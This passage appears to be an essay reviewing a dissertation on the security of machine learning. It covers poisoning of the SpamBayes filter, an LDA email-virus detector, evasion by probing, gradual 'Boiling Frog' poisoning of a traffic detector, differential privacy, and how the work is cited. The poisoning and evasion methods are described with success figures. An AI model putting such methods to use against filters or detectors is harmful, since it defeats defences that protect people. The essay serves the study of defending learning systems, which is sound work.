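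Mason brought the spam-filter paper to the SpamBayes mailing list in April 2008. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) called it very similar to the 2004 report and said he had not seen spammers use such attacks in the four years since. He suggested limiting the number of tokens that a filter learns from each message, and thought RONI might be worth implementing. A token limit would be a simple defence against emails with 90,000 words, but probably not against a focused attack, whose emails can be short. Van Gasse (2008) replied under the same title that he already did something like RONI by intuition when training a filter by hand. The exchange shows some interest among practitioners, but not whether the developers of SpamBayes planned to change anything.

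Nelson later reproduced a few real emails that look like dictionary or focused attacks, with many rare words and no advertisement. Their senders may have had another purpose.

### Detecting email viruses

Chapter 4 is about defence, specifically how an administrator could detect which of an organisation's computers have an email virus using only the messages they send. Antivirus companies had to write a new signature for each virus, which took them over seven hours on average for one outbreak in February 2005. A program that recognises unusual behaviour might react sooner.

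An email-virus detector can use one model of normal behaviour for everybody, which ignores differences between people, or a separate model for each user, which has almost no data on a new employee. Barreno tries to combine the two approaches with Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), a statistical method that David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan had developed for sorting documents by topic. Here, a topic is a style of email. The styles that emerged from the data included long forwarded messages and short messages with an empty or one-word subject line. All users share the same styles, but each mixes them in different proportions.

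The model assumes that a user picks a style for each email according to personal proportions, and that the style determines the probable values of ten features, such as the number of words in the body and the number of recipients in the last five emails. A new user starts with proportions typical of the whole organisation, and these shift as the user sends more mail. For example, suppose two styles have starting weights of 6 and 4, so the model expects 60% of a new user's email to be in the first style. If the user's first ten emails are all in the second style, the weights become 6 and 14, and the first style's expected share falls to 30%. After 90 such emails, it is 6%.

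Barreno trained one LDA model on normal users and another on viruses. To classify an email, the program calculates how likely the email is under each model and chooses the model that gives the higher likelihood.

The normal email came from Enron employees, and the virus email came from nine real viruses that researchers had run on virtual machines. In each test, Barreno held out one virus and trained the virus model on the other eight. He then inserted 100 emails from the held-out virus into the mail of an employee whose mail was new to the program. The program could adapt to up to 50 of the employee's own emails before the test began. Barreno compared LDA with a global model, a per-user model and a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible gap.

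| Method | Virus emails missed, eight viruses | Virus emails missed, MyDoom.m | Normal emails flagged as viruses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 2–33% | 81% | 11–20% |
| Global model | 2–28% | 83% | 10–17% |
| Per-user model | 2–21% | 74% | 11–23% |
| Support vector machine | 22–89% | 95% | 3–6% |

LDA missed 2% or 3% of the emails from six of the viruses, 33% from Bagle.f and 26% from MyDoom.b. It failed on MyDoom.m, whose subject lines and text vary widely. LDA missed fewer virus emails than the support vector machine in every test, but raised about three times as many false alarms. Barreno ran the support vector machine with its default settings, and settings that balanced the two errors differently might have made it look better or worse.

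The false alarms would be a serious problem in an office. At LDA's average rate of about 16%, an uninfected user who sends 30 emails a day would set off about five alarms. An infected machine usually sends many messages, so an administrator could wait for several alarms from a machine before disconnecting it. Barreno doesn't test such a rule, although the system is meant to find infected machines.

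The results also give little support to the chapter's central idea, that combining shared and personal information helps. The global model has no personal part, yet it raised slightly fewer false alarms than LDA for all nine viruses and missed about the same share of virus emails on average (both about 17%). Barreno acknowledges that the two performed almost equally and suggests that 50 emails may be too few to learn a person's habits, or that the features may leave out what distinguishes one person from another. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment can't confirm either.

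Another possible weakness is that six of the nine test viruses had relatives in the training data. Three were versions of Bagle and three were versions of MyDoom, so when one was tested, the training data included the other two. However, this doesn't seem to explain the good results. LDA missed only 2% or 3% of emails from the three viruses without relatives (BubbleBoy, Netsky.d and Sobig.f), and its three worst results were all for viruses with relatives.

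Barreno writes in the abstract that the defence "successfully captures many viruses designed to evade detection". This fairly describes the results for six of the nine viruses, leaving aside the false alarms. But the virus writers were trying to evade the antivirus software of the time, not this detector. Most of MyDoom.m's emails got through just because their text varied, and an attacker who knew which ten features the detector measured could probably evade it more often.

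## The questions it left open and where it has been cited

Barreno had no way to calculate how much an attacker would gain from knowing the virus detector's ten features. The closing chapter raises six open questions, and four of them are about similar problems of what the attacker and defender each know, what they can hide, and what they gain by hiding it. The other two are how to measure an attacker's effort and whether data about individual users helps most against targeted attacks.

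Barreno returned to the subject in October 2008 with seven coauthors, six of whom had worked on the papers behind the dissertation. *Open problems in the security of learning* (Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues, 2008) proposes three directions for research: finding bounds on how far an attacker can influence a learner, working out how much different kinds of information and influence help the attacker, and developing techniques for secure learning. Putting bounds first is a change from the dissertation five months earlier, which left out the 2006 paper's lower bound on the attacker's work. The abstract doesn't mention leaked private data, hidden attacks or per-user data, which all have their own headings in the dissertation.

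### How much work an attack takes

Barreno wanted a general framework for measuring both the effort an attack requires and the effectiveness of a defence. He thought that robust statistics, prediction with experts, and Lowd and Meek's work on probing might all contribute to it, but their measures use different units. The breakdown point in robust statistics is a share of the training data, regret in prediction with experts is an amount of loss, and Lowd and Meek count probes. Combining these measures would first require deciding, for example, how many probes are equivalent to one poisoned message.

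Barreno reports the strength of the SpamBayes attacks mainly as a percentage of the training messages. The filter's formula for word scores implies that this measure works well for ordinary words but poorly for rare ones.

In an inbox of 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails raised one word's score from 0.09 to 0.68. In an inbox ten times as large, where the word appears in ten times as many messages, the same 101 emails raise the score only to 0.23, and the attacker needs about 1,010 to reach 0.68. But a new colleague's name may appear in just ten legitimate emails however large the inbox is, and 101 attack emails raise its score to about 0.9 in either inbox. An attacker therefore has to send more emails to ruin the whole filter for a larger inbox, but may not need more to block an email full of unusual names.

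Nelson made progress on exploratory attacks by generalising Lowd and Meek's approach. In his version, the attacker has an ideal message and looks for one close to it that the filter will deliver. The attacker succeeds by finding a deliverable message whose distance from the ideal is at most 1 + ε times the minimum for any deliverable message. If the minimum is 20 and ε is 0.1, a distance of up to 22 is enough. The filter's security is measured by the number of probes the attacker needs to find such a message.

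Nelson studied classifiers in which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. These include linear classifiers and the spherical outlier detector from the 2006 paper. He found efficient ways to evade the whole family under some measures of distance, so a defender can't rely on the attacker running out of probes.

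These results assume that the attacker can turn any point the algorithm chooses into a real input. A spammer might calculate that the next probe should have certain features, but find that no readable email has them. Nelson lists this as an open problem, along with how hard it is to evade a classifier that gives partly random answers.

A count of probes is also less informative if the classifier changes between them. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) describes this problem with current models that companies offer only through an online interface. The companies may patch a model whenever someone publishes a new attack, often without saying so, and researchers can then hardly reproduce a result or compare two methods fairly.

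### Can a learner have a secret key?

Chapter 2 suggests hiding the training data or the features from attackers. In the closing chapter, Barreno worries that this might be security through obscurity, the discredited practice of relying on nobody finding out how a system works. Cryptographers avoid it by publishing the cipher and hiding only the key, which is enough to protect the message if the cipher is good. Barreno asks whether a learner has anything like a key, information that would make the attacker's task prohibitively difficult if it stayed hidden. He cites Ronald Rivest's 1991 observation that learning resembles codebreaking, but says his own question is slightly different. In his question, the codebreaker is the attacker, who tries to work out the classifier's rule and find harmful inputs that it accepts.

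There are reasons to doubt that such a key exists. A cryptographic key is random, but Barreno concedes in chapter 2 that training data can rarely be completely secret. An attacker who can observe a classifier's decisions also learns something about it.

Another problem is that partial knowledge can be enough to attack a learning system. Someone who learns 30% of a 128-bit key still has about 2⁹⁰ possibilities to try. In the focused attack on SpamBayes, guessing 30% of the target email's words was enough to change its label 60% of the time. The secret there was an email, not the classifier, but Lowd and Meek's attackers didn't need to reconstruct the whole classifier either.

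Nelson took a stricter position in 2010. He adopted Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system's security shouldn't depend on unrealistic expectations of secrecy, and generally assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. But he listed Barreno's question as open, asking which parts of a learning system a defender can keep secret and whether doing so helps. He also asked what a malicious insider could do, a natural concern when a defence relies on secrecy.

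### Putting a price on information

Barreno also wanted to measure the value of information and include it in the game's cost function. He suggested three sources of data: the success of the focused attack as the attacker learns more of the target email, the improvement in the virus detector as it sees more of a user's mail, and Lowd and Meek's probe counts.

The focused attack is the most promising of these. Suppose a contractor would gain $10,000 by blocking a competitor's bid. At the success rates Barreno and colleagues reported in 2010, guessing 90% of the bid's words instead of 30% raises the expected gain from $7,000 to $10,000, so the extra knowledge is worth up to $3,000. However, the less informed attacker mostly got emails marked "unsure", and the customer might still find the bid among them. The calculation should also include the dollar value of that outcome.

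The virus detector is a less useful source, because giving it more of a user's mail generally lowered its false-positive rate by only a few percentage points.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes a later experiment that comes closer to what Barreno had in mind. A detector learns the normal pattern of traffic in a large computer network and raises an alarm when traffic departs from it. The attacker plans to flood one route and prepares by sending junk traffic along it while the detector is learning. The detector learns to treat large swings on that route as normal, so it is more likely to miss the flood. The researchers compared an uninformed attacker with one who had local information and one who had global information. The comparison measures how much knowledge helps the attacker in one attack on one detector, but the unit of measurement would not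 carry over to a spam filter.

### The hospital's spam filter

In most of the dissertation, an attacker wants information to mount a better attack, but Barreno points out that the information may itself be the goal. For example, a hospital spam filter trained on the medical staff's email may contain sensitive medical information in its internal state. Anyone who obtains the filter, or queries it enough times, might learn something about a patient. Barreno says such leaks could be a concern for personal privacy, business secrecy or regulatory compliance, but proposes no remedy.

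Huang and colleagues discuss one: differential privacy, a definition due to Cynthia Dwork. It applies to any procedure M that takes a database and releases a partly random answer. M is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record and every possible answer t,

log [ Pr(M(D₁) = t) / Pr(M(D₂) = t) ] ≤ ε

When ε is 0.1, changing one record can make any answer at most about 10.5% more likely. Someone who sees the answer therefore learns very little about any one record.

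The usual method is to add random noise. Suppose the hospital wants to publish the share of its emails that mention a certain drug. With 10,000 emails, changing one moves the true share by at most 0.0001. The noise has to average about 1/ε times that amount. If ε is 0.1, this is 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point. With 100 emails, the noise would average ten percentage points, and the published figure would be nearly useless.

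This protection holds even against an attacker who knows every record except one. The attacker could try each possible value of the missing record, simulate the answers each would produce, and compare them with the real answers. If ε is small enough, the differences are too slight to detect without a very large number of questions. This also holds if the attacker chose the other records, so the guarantee covers causative attacks as well as exploratory ones.

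Differential privacy wouldn't solve all of Barreno's problem. A spam filter has a separate score for each of many thousands of words, and one email can affect hundreds of them, so publishing the filter would require much more noise than publishing a single percentage. The definition also protects individual records but not facts that many records share. If a hundred emails discuss a planned merger and ε is 0.1, the definition allows them to jointly change the odds of an answer by a factor of up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which is no protection for a business secret. Huang and colleagues describe proofs that strong privacy and high accuracy are sometimes incompatible, whatever the method.

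Randomness has been less successful elsewhere. Chapter 2 of the dissertation suggests it as a defence against probing. Huang and colleagues write that they too had suspected it might help against integrity and availability attacks, but that "few positive results are known".

### Attackers who hide, and defenders who know their users

Barreno gives two reasons for attackers to hide their activity. An attack may need time to work, or may bring in more the longer it goes unnoticed. The attacker may also want to leave no evidence for the police, or no clue about where the next attack will come. Barreno suggests adding the risk of exposure to the attacker's costs but admits that this risk would be hard to quantify.

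In one version of the network traffic experiment, which the researchers call "Boiling Frog", the attacker increases the junk traffic by a fixed percentage every week, and the detector retrains each time on the traffic it has accepted. Over ten weeks, the junk traffic quadruples at 15% a week but grows by only about a tenth at 1%. Nelson reports that growth of 5% or 15% made the detector miss many more attacks within a few weeks, while slower growth took many weeks to do the same damage but was harder to notice. A defender could use these results to decide how often to check a detector against data from months ago. Nelson left open whether a defender can recognise probing and whether false answers would mislead the attacker.

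Barreno's last question is whether an organisation should train one spam filter on all its staff's mail or a separate filter for each person. He suspects that personal data is more useful against targeted attacks, because only a filter trained on a person's normal mail would detect messages that are unusual for that person. Shared data might be more useful against indiscriminate attacks, which aren't tailored to anyone. He says the evidence is inconclusive.

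The virus experiment can't settle this, because none of its nine viruses was aimed at a particular person. A personal filter's small training set is also a weakness. If each of 100 employees has 1,000 messages, ten attack emails sent to one of them make up about 1% of that person's training data but only 0.01% of a shared filter's. In the 2010 experiments, about ten emails in an inbox of 1,000 were enough for a focused attack. So, at least for causative attacks, personal filters could make targeted attacks easier, which is the opposite of what Barreno expected.

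### Who cites the dissertation, and for what

The papers that the dissertation came from are the more obvious source to cite for this research, but two works by Barreno's former collaborators cite the dissertation itself. Nelson cites it in his own dissertation, together with the 2010 article, as the place where the group expanded its 2006 framework and used it to classify earlier research. He then organises his dissertation around that framework. The textbook *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), lists Barreno's dissertation in its bibliography, along with the 2006 paper and the 2010 article. Its four authors had all written papers with Barreno.

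The 2011 paper by Huang and colleagues, which has the same title as the book, illustrates how the ideas spread without the dissertation. Four of the five coauthors had written papers with Barreno, and they thank him in the acknowledgments. But they credit the taxonomy to the 2006 paper and cite neither the dissertation nor the 2010 article.

Huang and colleagues also list the attack types with the older definitions of exploratory and availability attacks, much as the 2006 paper gave them, although Barreno had revised both by 2008. Just below the list, they explain the axes in terms closer to the revised definitions, with availability attacks causing false positives. They also include a version of the game between attacker and defender, which isn't in the 2006 paper. The later ideas therefore do appear in their paper, but a reader who followed its citation for the taxonomy would find the earlier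 version.

Their main addition is privacy, a third kind of security violation alongside integrity and availability. The scheme now covers the hospital's spam filter. With three kinds of violation and two options on each of the other two axes, it has twelve classes of attack instead of eight.

The vocabulary is still in use. In the open textbook *Winning the Battle for Secure ML*, Maaroof (2025) divides attacks into "causative" and "exploratory", and also uses the newer names "poisoning" and "evasion". Maaroof defines exploratory attacks as gathering information to get past defences, which is again close to the 2006 meaning. But Maaroof also considers two limits that Barreno's three axes leave out, namely how many training and test examples an attacker can modify and which changes would stop a malicious input from working.
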